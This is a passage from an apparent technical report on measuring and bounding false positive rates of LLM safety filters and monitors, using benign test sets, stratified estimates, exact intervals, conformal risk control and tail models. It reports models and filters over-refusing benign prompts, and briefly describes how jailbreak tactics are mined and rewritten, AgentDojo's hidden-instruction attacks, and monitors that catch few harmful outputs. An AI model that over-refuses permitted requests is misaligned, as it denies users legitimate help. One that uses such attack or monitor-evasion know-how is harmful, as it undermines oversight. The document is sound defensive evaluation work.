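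### Public test sets as candidate strata

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions of dangerous terms and historical events. Another 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". An operator could use the safe prompts as an easy group of benign test cases that contain trigger words. However, each is a single English sentence, and with only 25 per type, one more refusal raises a type's refusal rate by four percentage points. By 2024, Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too simple for the best models, because Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of it properly.

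OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories such as violence and privacy. A language model created the prompts by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones on a related subject. For example, a question about killing a person might become a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. The full set could serve as a stratum of topic-based hard negatives, and the subset of about 1,000 prompts could serve as a harder stratum.

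The closest match for adversarial negatives is the set of benign jailbreak-form prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts with responses that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. The collection also includes harmful requests in jailbreak form, plain harmful requests, and plain benign requests that resemble the plain harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness* reports that Llama-3-8B refused 22.4% of the benign jailbreak-form prompts in WildJailbreak's test set and 20.2% of similar prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, but only 4.5% of WildGuardMix's plain benign prompts. The order reversed for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 14.3% of the benign jailbreak-form prompts from WildJailbreak and 21.8% of those from WildGuardMix.

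BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, sorts prompts along two separate axes, harmfulness and adversarial form. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, it has 990 direct prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 adversarial versions. Some adversarial versions encode the text, some wrap it in a story, and others come from an automatic attack generator.

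Varying a prompt's harmfulness and its jailbreak formatting separately shows which of the two a filter reacts to. In early 2025, CeSIA found that some specialised filters flagged every question inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, yet often let through a direct question about making a bomb. These filters would score very well on a test that contained only jailbreaks.

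But the overall BELLS score doesn't penalise this behaviour on benign prompts. Half of the score comes from the FPR on direct benign prompts, and a quarter each from detection of direct and adversarial harmful prompts. CeSIA left out borderline and benign adversarial prompts, arguing that adversarial form makes even a benign request ambiguous. An operator who cares about benign adversarial prompts needs to check the FPR on them separately.

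The invented service's four strata have a related weakness, because they combine topic and form in a single scale. A request for a hot chocolate recipe inside a jailbreak template fits none of them, since its topic is far from biology but it has the form of an attack. Sorting by topic and form separately would give that request its own stratum, but would require more labelled cases.

### Hard test sets are not interchangeable

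Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same safeguards on the 100 benign prompts described above, which are counterparts to the attacks in the JailbreakBench benchmark, and on a sample of 400 benign prompts from OR-Bench. They counted every prompt that went unanswered, whether a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna refused it.

| Safeguard around Vicuna-7B | 100 matched benign prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
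| None | 8% | 16% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |

OR-Bench is harder than the matched prompts for some safeguards but not all. The refusal-priming prompt, an added instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, did more than twice as badly on OR-Bench. The guard model did somewhat worse, and the middle-layer probe did about the same. An operator who tested only on the matched prompts would rate the guard and that probe equally, even though the guard is ten points behind on OR-Bench.

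*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak detector, ReFuse, on a diffusion language model, which fills in many parts of a reply at once. With the detector, the model refused 0.74% of ordinary science, maths and programming tasks and 15.56% of XSTest prompts. It already refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts without any defence, so the detector added only about 3.3 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 180 prompts, in which case the difference is six refusals.

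The choice of test set also changed which defence looked better. The RPO defence led to fewer refusals of ordinary tasks than ReFuse (0.19%), but more refusals of XSTest prompts (28.33%). An operator comparing filters in this way should record the filter's own flags separately, or at least measure the refusal rate without the filter.

A high false positive rate doesn't always mean that the benign cases are hard. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard model on WildGuardMix. The guard flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, 7.6% of WildJailbreak's benign ones and 38.5% of the benign prompts in AEGIS 2.0, another safety dataset. Yet Sreedhar and colleagues describe AEGIS 2.0 prompts as simpler and less adversarial than those in WildGuardMix. Versions of the same guard trained on other datasets flagged only about 13% of the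 benign AEGIS prompts. A likely explanation is that WildGuardMix and AEGIS 2.0 were labeled by different standards for what counts as unsafe.

### Finding more hard negatives

The most realistic hard negatives come from live traffic. At threshold 2, the invented filter flags about 466 exchanges a day, and about 150 of them are hard or adversarial negatives. A reviewer who reads only flagged exchanges will find such a case in about one of every three, compared with one in a thousand exchanges read at random. These cases are useful for training, but they can't be used to measure the FPR at that threshold, because the filter flagged every one of them.

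For a test set, the operator should select candidates by some other means, such as topic. Suppose a simple topic search finds all 11,000 biology exchanges each day, and one in 11 of them is hard or adversarial. Collecting 200 adversarial negatives would mean reading about 22,000 exchanges instead of two million, spread over at least two days. A real search would miss some cases, and it might be most likely to miss those with the most unusual wording.

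Experts can write cases that have not yet appeared in traffic. Röttger and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, using online dictionaries and GPT-4 to suggest words with more than one meaning. Handwritten cases have clear labels and are built in a known way, but a one-sentence question may look nothing like a working scientist's long, untidy request.

Rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones is a faster way to get hard benign cases. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in batches of 20, because batches of 50 became repetitive. Mixtral then turned each request into five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to be refused.

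The model's first prompts relied on shortcuts, such as setting crimes in films or requesting instructions for making a bomb that complied with the law. Cui and colleagues banned fictional framings and words like "safe" and "legal", and supplied five good examples, which made the results more varied. If a test set contains such shortcuts, a filter could pass it by recognising a stock phrase.

Models can also rewrite a harmless request in the form of an attack. *WildTeaming at Scale* draws its attack tactics from real chat logs. A moderation tool picked out suspect conversations, and a second step kept prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then extracted tactics from about 16,850 prompts, guided by 35 tactics that researchers had identified by hand. Examples include opening with a content warning and disguising harm as humour. To build an attack, a language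 model rewrites a plain request using several of these tactics.

The same system produced the adversarial benign prompts, so their form draws on what real users do, even though the requests themselves are synthetic. When generating attacks, the system discards rewrites that have drifted off topic or become low-risk. An operator generating benign cases needs to check instead that the added story has not made a harmless request harmful.

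A filter's scores for synthetic negatives may also partly reflect the style of the model that wrote them. In a similar case, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their early-layer probe separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The invented operator can compare the scores of its synthetic adversarial negatives with those of its 12 real ones, but with so few real cases, the comparison will reveal only a large mismatch.

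### Near-duplicates

A model can produce thousands of prompts that contain far fewer distinct ideas. OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts come from at most 20,000 harmful seeds, and prompts that share a seed may succeed or fail together. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a sample of n is worth when it comes in families of size m:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between flags within a family. For illustration, if ρ were 0.5, 200 prompts in families of five would give only as much information as about 67 independent ones.

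Röttger and colleagues avoided repetition by varying vocabulary and sentence structure within each type and never testing the same double meaning twice. For larger sets, the operator can convert texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and group those that lie close together. *WildTeaming at Scale* grouped its tactics' definitions this way, because tactics with very different names sometimes had the same definition. This reduced about 105,000 entries to 5,688 groups.

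### Wrong labels

When a harmful case is mislabelled as benign, correctly flagging it counts as an error and raises the measured FPR. At threshold 2, the invented filter flags 24 of 200 hard negatives, or 12%, and fails a 10% cap. If six of those 24 were really attacks, meaning 3% of the hard negatives were mislabelled, the FPR would be 18 out of 194, or 9.3%, and the filter would pass.

OR-Bench used a majority vote of three language models to remove prompts that were still harmful after rewriting. When Cui and colleagues checked the panel, it let through 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. They calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote would be harmful. They estimate that the actual share before the vote was below 10%.

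An error rate of 1.8% across 80,000 prompts means about 1,400 are mislabeled, which is more than the whole hard subset. Other models are also most likely to refuse these mislabeled prompts, and prompts are chosen for the subset because models refuse them, so its share of wrong labels could be far higher than 1.8%. The same risk applies whenever an operator selects cases because models disagree with their labels.

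Liu and colleagues checked labels in stages. A language model relabelled each case, and if its label differed from the original, it judged the case three more times. Experts then confirmed or rejected each unanimous new label, and cases with split votes became "borderline". The team kept about 1.12 million of the 1.92 million cases.

Human review doesn't settle every split vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed had an automatic grader judge five times whether each reply to an attack was harmful. When the five judgements split, a human annotator agreed with the grader's majority no more often than chance. If an operator deletes all such cases, the test set will have fewer doubtful labels but will be easier than live traffic. Putting them in a separate borderline stratum keeps the hard cases without mixing their doubtful labels into the rest of the set.

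### Keeping training cases out of the test set

A filter tested on cases it was trained on will appear to make fewer errors than it would on new ones. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve this, because training on other cases from the same source can also lower its test error. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, safety training made Llama-3-8B refuse most benign prompts written in jailbreak form. Adding benign jailbreak-form prompts from WildJailbreak to the training data partly reversed this, reducing refusals by 35 to 49 points on WildJailbreak's separate test prompts but by only 29 to 35 points on similar prompts from WildGuardMix.

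Comparisons between filters can be unfair for the same reason. Islam and colleagues note that GuardReasoner, a rival to their guard, was trained on data from the three collections used to test it, so its scores on them don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar material.

The operator should therefore divide cases by source, seed and attack template before training, and keep every rewrite of a seed on the same side of the split. It should separate the calibration set from the training data in the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds on 805 general instructions that appeared in neither the test sets nor the probes' training data. The hypothetical operator should keep its 12 real adversarial negatives out of training and train on synthetic ones instead.

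## Measuring false positives at each difficulty level, and what small samples can guarantee

An operator that has sorted its benign cases by difficulty and kept them out of training can count how many the filter flags at each difficulty level, then estimate the false positive rate (FPR) for each level and overall. With enough cases, it can also choose a threshold that keeps the FPR below a limit with a stated confidence. The hypothetical service's 12 adversarial negatives are enough for a rough estimate, but too few to guarantee an FPR below about 22%.

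### The overall rate and its standard error

The overall FPR in the running example is a *stratified estimate*:

overall FPR = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Each W is a stratum's share of benign traffic, and each p is the fraction of that stratum's labelled cases that the filter flags. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each labelled case by the number of cases it represents. On the invented service, an everyday case represents about 49 exchanges a day and an adversarial case about 8.

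If the labelled cases are a random sample of their stratum, the variance of the estimate is

variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

where each n is a stratum's number of labelled cases. The square root of the variance is the standard error. At threshold 2 it comes to about 104 false flags a day, around an estimate of 448.

The everyday stratum accounts for 90% of that variance, even though it has 20,000 of the 22,212 labelled cases. Its FPR estimate is based on only four flagged cases, each of which adds 49 false flags a day to the estimated total. The adversarial stratum accounts for less than 2% because it has little traffic. An operator can therefore have a fairly good estimate of the overall FPR while knowing very little about the adversarial FPR.

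Stratifying can reduce the number of labels needed. Fogliato and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, using the models' own predictions to form the strata. Compared with simple random sampling, stratifying cut the labels needed for a given precision about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but did not reduce them on a third. Such strata work for estimating an overall rate, but using them to measure difficulty would be circular, because they come from the predictions of the model being tested.

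### Exact intervals for each stratum

The textbook 95% interval for one stratum's FPR is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It uses a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when the filter flags few cases. If the filter flags nothing, the interval has zero width, wrongly implying that the FPR is certain to be zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this interval as poor and erratic for rates near 0 or 1, particularly in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for any test with fewer than a few hundred cases.

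The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Suppose the filter flags k of n cases. The lower limit is the FPR at which k or more flags would occur in 2.5% of samples, and the upper limit is the FPR at which k or fewer would. For 5 flags in 12 cases, the limits are about 15% and 72%. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, but it is often wider than necessary.

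| Stratum (invented, threshold 2) | Flagged | FPR | Exact 95% interval | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 4 of 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.005% to 0.051% | 54 to 506 |
| On-topic | 20 of 2,000 | 1% | 0.61% to 1.54% | 61 to 154 |
| Hard | 24 of 200 | 12% | 7.8% to 17.3% | 71 to 156 |
| Adversarial | 5 of 12 | 42% | 15% to 72% | 15 to 72 |

At threshold 2, the sample false positive rate for the hard stratum exceeds the 10% cap, but its interval includes 10%, so the true rate may be within the cap. At threshold 3, the classifier flags 10 of the 200 hard cases, and the interval, 2.4% to 9.0%, is entirely below the cap.

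The four upper limits add up to 888 false flags a day, which is also within the 1,000 that an overall budget of 0.1% allows. That sum is pessimistic, since four independent estimates are unlikely to all be that far too low. A common alternative is to square the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, add the squares, and take the square root to get the distance from the total estimate to its upper limit. Doing the same with the lower limits gives a range of about 290 to 770 a day.

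Measuring a low false positive rate (FPR) takes many cases. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, advises labeling about 4/(r²p) benign cases to measure a small FPR p to within a relative error r. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within a quarter of its value therefore takes 64,000 cases. The hypothetical everyday rate of 0.02% would take 320,000, or 16 times as many as the operator has. In Berlin's own test, on card-fraud data, 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions exceeded a threshold meant to flag 0.01%. Even with that many cases, the exact confidence interval ran from 0.005% to 0.016%, with an upper limit about three times the lower one.

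Published false positive rates for hard negatives are much less certain. Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probe flagged 11.48% of multi-turn hard negatives. The reported percentages suggest this was 7 of 61, in which case the exact confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 22%.

All these intervals assume independent cases. If 200 synthetic prompts contain only as much information as 67 independent ones, as in the earlier example of prompts in families of five, the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one calculated from the formula.

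### Errors in the traffic shares

The traffic shares are also estimates. If the operator underestimates a stratum's traffic, its estimate of false flags will be too low by the number of uncounted exchanges times the stratum's FPR. At threshold 2, an extra 100 exchanges a day would add 0.02 false flags if they were everyday, 12 if they were hard and 42 if they were adversarial. If adversarial negatives made up 0.03% of traffic instead of 0.01%, the filter would raise about 531 false flags a day instead of 448.

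The simplest way to estimate the shares is to sort a random sample of m exchanges into strata. The resulting errors in the shares add this much to the variance of the overall FPR:

(W₁p₁² + W₂p₂² + … − overall FPR²) / m

With m = 10,000, this is a standard error of about 56 false flags a day. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard error rises from 104 to about 118.

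The overall estimate is hardly any worse, but the rarest stratum's share remains very uncertain. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one adversarial negative. If it contained exactly one, the exact interval for the service's adversarial traffic would run from 3 to 557 exchanges a day.

A topic search narrows this range. Suppose the search finds 11,000 biology exchanges a day and the operator sorts a random 2,000 of them. The operator should find about 18 adversarial negatives, which would put the daily total between 59 and 156. The operator also has to check a random sample of the traffic the search leaves out, because even a tiny fraction of those 989,000 exchanges could outnumber the cases found.

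### Where to spend the next labels

*Neyman allocation*, a method from survey statistics, divides a labelling budget so as to minimise the variance of the overall rate. Each stratum receives labels in proportion to

W × √(p(1 − p))

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows why this works. For an error rate, adding one label to a stratum that already has n lowers the variance by W²p(1 − p)/(n(n + 1)). Placing each new label where that reduction is largest gives the best possible allocation.

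| Stratum (invented, threshold 2) | Neyman share of labels | Out of 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 91.3% | 1,826 |
| On-topic | 6.5% | 130 |
| Hard | 1.9% | 38 |
| Adversarial | 0.3% | 6 |

This division is right for the overall FPR, which 100 exchanges a day can barely affect. But if the operator wants to limit how often the filter blocks adversarial negatives, six cases are nearly useless. Even if the filter flagged none of them, the true FPR could be as high as 39%.

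The adversarial stratum gets even fewer labels when the allocation accounts for what each label costs. Morikawa and colleagues do this by dividing each stratum's weight by the square root of its cost per label. With the topic search, a reviewer reads about 110 biology exchanges to find one adversarial negative. If an adversarial label therefore costs 110 times as much as any other, the adversarial share of the labels falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.

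Neyman allocation also requires the error rates the operator is trying to measure. An operator might estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a pilot of 200 everyday cases has a 96% chance of containing no flags. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would give no further labels to the stratum that contributes most of the variance. On a dataset of online comments, Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that rely on such pilots could have errors more than ten times those of the ideal allocation. Their method draws each stratum's variance at random from the values that remain plausible, so it keeps sampling strata whose variance is still uncertain. Its error stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation's.

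The sample size needed to check a separate cap on each stratum depends on the cap rather than on traffic. If the true FPR is about half the cap α, a sample of 12/α cases would contain about six flags, which puts the 95% upper limit just below α. An unlucky sample will contain more flags, so the operator may need extra cases. Caps of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 10% on the four invented strata would require about 12,000, 1,200, 120 and 120 cases.

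The operator already has enough everyday, on-topic and hard cases, so it should use its next 108 labels on adversarial negatives. Neyman allocation, which aims to estimate the overall false positive rate as precisely as possible, would put most of them on everyday exchanges. There is little reason to use many labels on that rate, because a shadow test like Anthropic's gives an upper limit for it.

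### What a sample without flags can show

Suppose the filter flags none of n benign cases. If the true FPR is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. With 12 cases, it gives an upper limit of 22%, while the approximation gives 25%. The limit is one-sided, which suits a cap, whereas the intervals above leave 2.5% on each side.

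Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small drug trials, where doctors may mistake an absence of side effects for proof of safety. The same caution applies to public test sets. GPT-4 refused none of the 25 XSTest questions set in a safe context. If those questions are a random sample of their kind, that result is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11%.

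The rule also shows that the invented operator must check a large sample of the traffic outside its topic search. Even if it read 3,000 of those exchanges and found no hard or adversarial negatives, the upper limit on their share would be 0.1%, or about 989 exchanges a day. That is nearly as many as it had counted in both strata.

The same formula applies when the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among its n benign cases. Let q be the lowest threshold at which the true FPR is no more than α. The operator's threshold is too low only if all n scores fall below q, and the chance of that is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep it at or below 5%, the operator needs

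n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| FPR limit | Benign cases needed for 95% confidence | Biology exchanges to read to find that many adversarial negatives (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,190 |
| 5% | 59 | 6,490 |
| 1% | 299 | 32,890 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 329,450 |

The last row represents a month of the hypothetical service's biology traffic. The cases must also come from the stratum the limit applies to, so 20,000 everyday exchanges don't support a guarantee for the adversarial stratum.

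### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

A threshold at the highest benign score lets through many attacks. With more than the minimum number of cases, the operator can choose a lower one and keep the same confidence. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, call their method for doing this an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any classifier that produces a score. For a safety filter, the steps are:

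1. Set aside n benign cases that played no part in training the filter.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold at the kth-lowest score would have a true FPR above α. This happens when at least k of the n scores fall below q, so the chance is v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.
4. Choose the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the accepted risk of breaking the limit, such as 5%.
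5. Flag new cases that score above the kth-lowest score.

The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If several cases share the same score, flagging only scores strictly above the threshold keeps the guarantee valid, though more conservative than necessary.

For the invented hard stratum, with 200 cases and a 10% limit, the algorithm chooses the 188th-lowest score as the threshold, which leaves 12 calibration cases (6%) above it. Ten cases score above 3 and 24 score above 2, so the algorithm would choose a threshold slightly below 3. The sample rate has to be 6%, rather than 10%, to give 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is within the limit. This gap shrinks as the sample grows.

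An operator who allows 10% of the sample to be flagged has no such margin. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the sample's negatives scored above it. The true FPR was below 5% only about half the time, and cross-validation did no better. If two of the 200 benign prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used for a 1% budget scored above the threshold, there would be a 68% chance that the true FPR exceeded 1%. The umbrella algorithm would not choose a threshold from that sample, because 200 is below the minimum of 299.

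The algorithm also extends to a cap for each stratum. The operator runs it separately on every stratum and uses the highest resulting threshold. All the caps then hold together with 95% confidence. No correction for multiple testing is needed because a shared threshold that is high enough for the stratum requiring the highest one is high enough for all of them.

Mislabelled calibration cases can make the threshold too high or too low. Attacks labelled as benign tend to score high and push the threshold up, so the filter misses more attacks than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the umbrella algorithm for label errors by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold. The opposite mistake is more dangerous to the false-positive guarantee, because if reviewers label the most suspicious benign cases as attacks, those cases drop out of the calibration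 set and the threshold will be too low.

### Conformal risk control

Another method gives a weaker guarantee from fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose a setting that keeps the *average* error at or below a limit. For an FPR, the operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of calibration cases that the threshold flags. The extra 1 treats the next benign case as though the filter had flagged it.

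To see why this works, suppose the n calibration cases and one new benign case all come from the same source. When they are ranked by score, the new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The filter can flag it only if it lands in the top k + 1, so the chance of flagging it is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1).

The *average* here is taken over repeated draws of both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. But an operator has only one calibration set and may use its threshold for months. If that set has unusually low-scoring cases, the FPR will stay above the limit as long as the threshold is in use.

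| Rule for a 10% cap (invented data) | Flags allowed, 200 hard cases | Chance that true FPR exceeds 10% | Flags allowed, 12 adversarial cases | Chance that true FPR exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample FPR at most 10% | 20 | 56% | 1 | 66% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 47% | 0 | 28% |
| Umbrella algorithm, 95% confidence | 12 | 3% | No valid threshold | n/a |

(The chances assume that the operator uses the full allowance and that no scores are tied.)

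With 12 adversarial negatives, conformal risk control can meet the 10% cap on average by setting the threshold at the highest of their scores. The average FPR is then 1/13, or 7.7%. But there is a 28% chance that the chosen threshold's FPR exceeds the cap, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 22%. For limiting harm to a small group of users, a high-confidence guarantee is usually more useful than an average one, because those users experience only the threshold the operator chose.

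Conformal risk control also works for other losses if the loss is bounded and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The FPR qualifies because raising the threshold never adds a flag. A weighted sum of false positives and missed attacks can move in either direction, because one error falls as the other rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average of such a loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount, so an operator that wants to limit a weighted sum can't simply apply this method.

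Neither method gives a useful guarantee below about 1/n (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026, *Extreme Binary Classification*), so going lower requires a model of the tail of the score distribution.

### The CRC Monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied conformal risk control to a monitor, now known as CRC Monitor, that checks a language model's output as the model writes it. After each step, such as a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation, a second model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold, and the operator can then stop the output or send it for review.

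A single alarm flags the whole output, so the researchers calibrated the threshold on complete safe outputs. For a given threshold, they measured the share of safe outputs that set off at least one alarm, then applied the formula above. They also tested a stricter version that limits the false alarm rate with high confidence, as the umbrella algorithm does.

The researchers compared CRC Monitor with e-valuator, a more complicated monitor that learns how scores typically develop in good and bad outputs and weighs the whole history of scores. They tested the monitors on maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and on FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges. CRC Monitor kept its average false alarm rate within the limit throughout. One version of e-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

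Detection rates varied much more. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar data, the simple monitors caught nearly every harmful output. They did much worse on the red-team conversations, where the scoring model was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, CRC Monitor caught 32% of the harmful conversations at a 20% false alarm limit, while e-valuator caught 54%. A filter can meet a false alarm guarantee and still catch very little, because the calibration uses only safe cases.

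CRC Monitor tended to raise alarms earlier. In the maths tests, it typically flagged a wrong solution about halfway through. But the measure of delay includes only the bad outputs that a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses the slow-developing ones can look faster than it is.

The method can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on harmful outputs and picks the least sensitive threshold that keeps the average miss rate within the limit. This would suit the first stage of a cascade. In the maths tests, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms.

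These tests are encouraging for ordinary error limits but provide little evidence about the lower rates a large chat service needs. One set of experiments used limits from 5% to 50%, whereas Anthropic tuned its filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

### Whether new cases resemble the calibration set

Both guarantees assume that new benign cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. Conformal risk control requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The umbrella algorithm requires the stronger condition that they are independent draws from one distribution.

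Turns in the same conversation are not independent, so counting each turn as a case would overstate the sample size. It would also measure the false positive rate per turn rather than per conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% false positive rate on each attempt at a task has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten independent attempts. An operator whose filter checks every turn should instead calibrate on the highest score from each benign conversation.

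If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the operator can sometimes correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration case by how much more common its kind is in the new traffic than in the calibration set. If vaccine questions doubled as a share of the hard stratum, each vaccine question in the calibration set would count twice. Weighting can't correct for kinds of request that the calibration set lacks.

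Gao tested monitors for AI agents, setting thresholds by rank with the same mathematics as the umbrella algorithm. One setting had only 23 independent benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% FPR limit, so the method set no threshold and the monitor flagged nothing. Gao does not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success.

Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The monitor had 100 benign calibration cases, enough to set a threshold with a 95% upper confidence limit of 8.9% on the false positive rate. On new tasks it flagged 14 of 75 benign cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result this high would have a 0.17% chance if the new cases came from the same population as the calibration cases. That assumption often fails for content and jailbreak filters too.

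## Extrapolating to scores higher than any observed

The umbrella algorithm needs about 30,000 benign cases to keep an FPR below 0.01% with 95% confidence, but the hypothetical operator has only 2,000 on-topic ones. Counting flags doesn't help at such low rates, because every threshold above the highest calibration score has a measured FPR of zero. To choose among those thresholds, the operator has to assume something about how quickly benign scores become rarer above the highest one observed.

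Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare high and low values, gives a general form for that assumption. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements, and an operator can use it to estimate the score that only one benign exchange in 10,000 would exceed.

### Fitting the upper tail

The usual method starts from a level u, high enough to leave only the upper tail but low enough that plenty of benign cases score above it. Those cases are the *exceedances*. The level is only a tool for the fit, and the filter's threshold will lie well above it. For nearly all continuous distributions, the exceedances come to follow one family of curves as u rises, the *generalized Pareto distribution*. In this family, the share of exceedances that lie more than y above u is

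(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0

The scale σ describes how far the exceedances spread, and the tail shape ξ describes how quickly they thin out. When ξ is 0, each equal increase in score removes the same fraction of the remaining cases. When ξ is positive, that fraction shrinks as scores rise, so very high scores remain possible. When ξ is negative, scores cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. Standard software finds the values of ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable.

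To get the FPR at a threshold y above u, the operator multiplies that share by ζ, the fraction of all negatives that score above u. Setting the result equal to the target α and solving for y gives

threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln(ζ/α) when ξ = 0

Suppose the invented operator wants an FPR of 0.01% on on-topic exchanges, or one false flag a day. Of its 2,000 on-topic negatives, 100 score above u = 0.7, so ζ is 5%. The fitted scale is 0.8. The threshold then depends on the tail shape:

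| Target FPR (invented) | Distance above u if ξ = −0.2 | If ξ = 0 | If ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.52 |
| 0.1% | 2.17 | 3.13 | 4.75 |
| 0.01% | 2.85 | 4.97 | 9.86 |

The shape hardly matters at 1%, where the operator could just count flags. At 0.01%, the largest distance is more than three times the smallest. If the operator assumes that ξ is 0, it sets the threshold at a score of 5.67. If ξ is actually 0.2, that threshold will flag about nine on-topic exchanges a day instead of one. If ξ is −0.2, no on-topic negative can score more than 4 above u, so the threshold could be lowered to catch more attacks without flagging any on-topic negatives.

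### What 100 exceedances leave open

The standard error of an estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances, when ξ is above −0.5. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses this classical result to work out how much data a claim about tail shape requires. With 100 exceedances and an estimated ξ of 0, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the data are compatible with all three columns of the table.

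Holding the scale at 0.8 overstates the spread a little, because in a real fit the scale changes with the shape. With a scale of 0.96 for ξ = −0.2 and 0.64 for ξ = 0.2, all three curves have the same average exceedance, and the thresholds for 0.01% are 3.4, 5.0 and 7.9 above u. The curves are similar within the range of the data. They predict 18 to 21 on-topic cases above a score of 2 and 4 to 7 above a score of 3, and the operator observed 20 and 6, so a plot of the fit would look good for any of them.

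More labels would help, but they would also make the extrapolation less necessary. Narrowing the interval for ξ to ±0.05 takes about 1,540 exceedances. If 5% of cases are exceedances, that requires about 31,000 on-topic negatives. With that many, the umbrella algorithm could set a threshold for the same 0.01% limit without modeling the tail.

Extrapolating from 2,000 cases is therefore useful mainly if the operator can justify an assumption about the shape ξ. If the operator knew that ξ was 0, only the scale would be uncertain, and the threshold would lie between about 4.0 and 5.9 above u.

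The method is also least useful for the strata with the fewest cases. The highest tenth of the 200 hard negatives provides only 20 exceedances, so the interval for ξ runs from about −0.44 to 0.44. The 12 adversarial negatives are too few to fit an upper tail.

### A safety margin above the highest score

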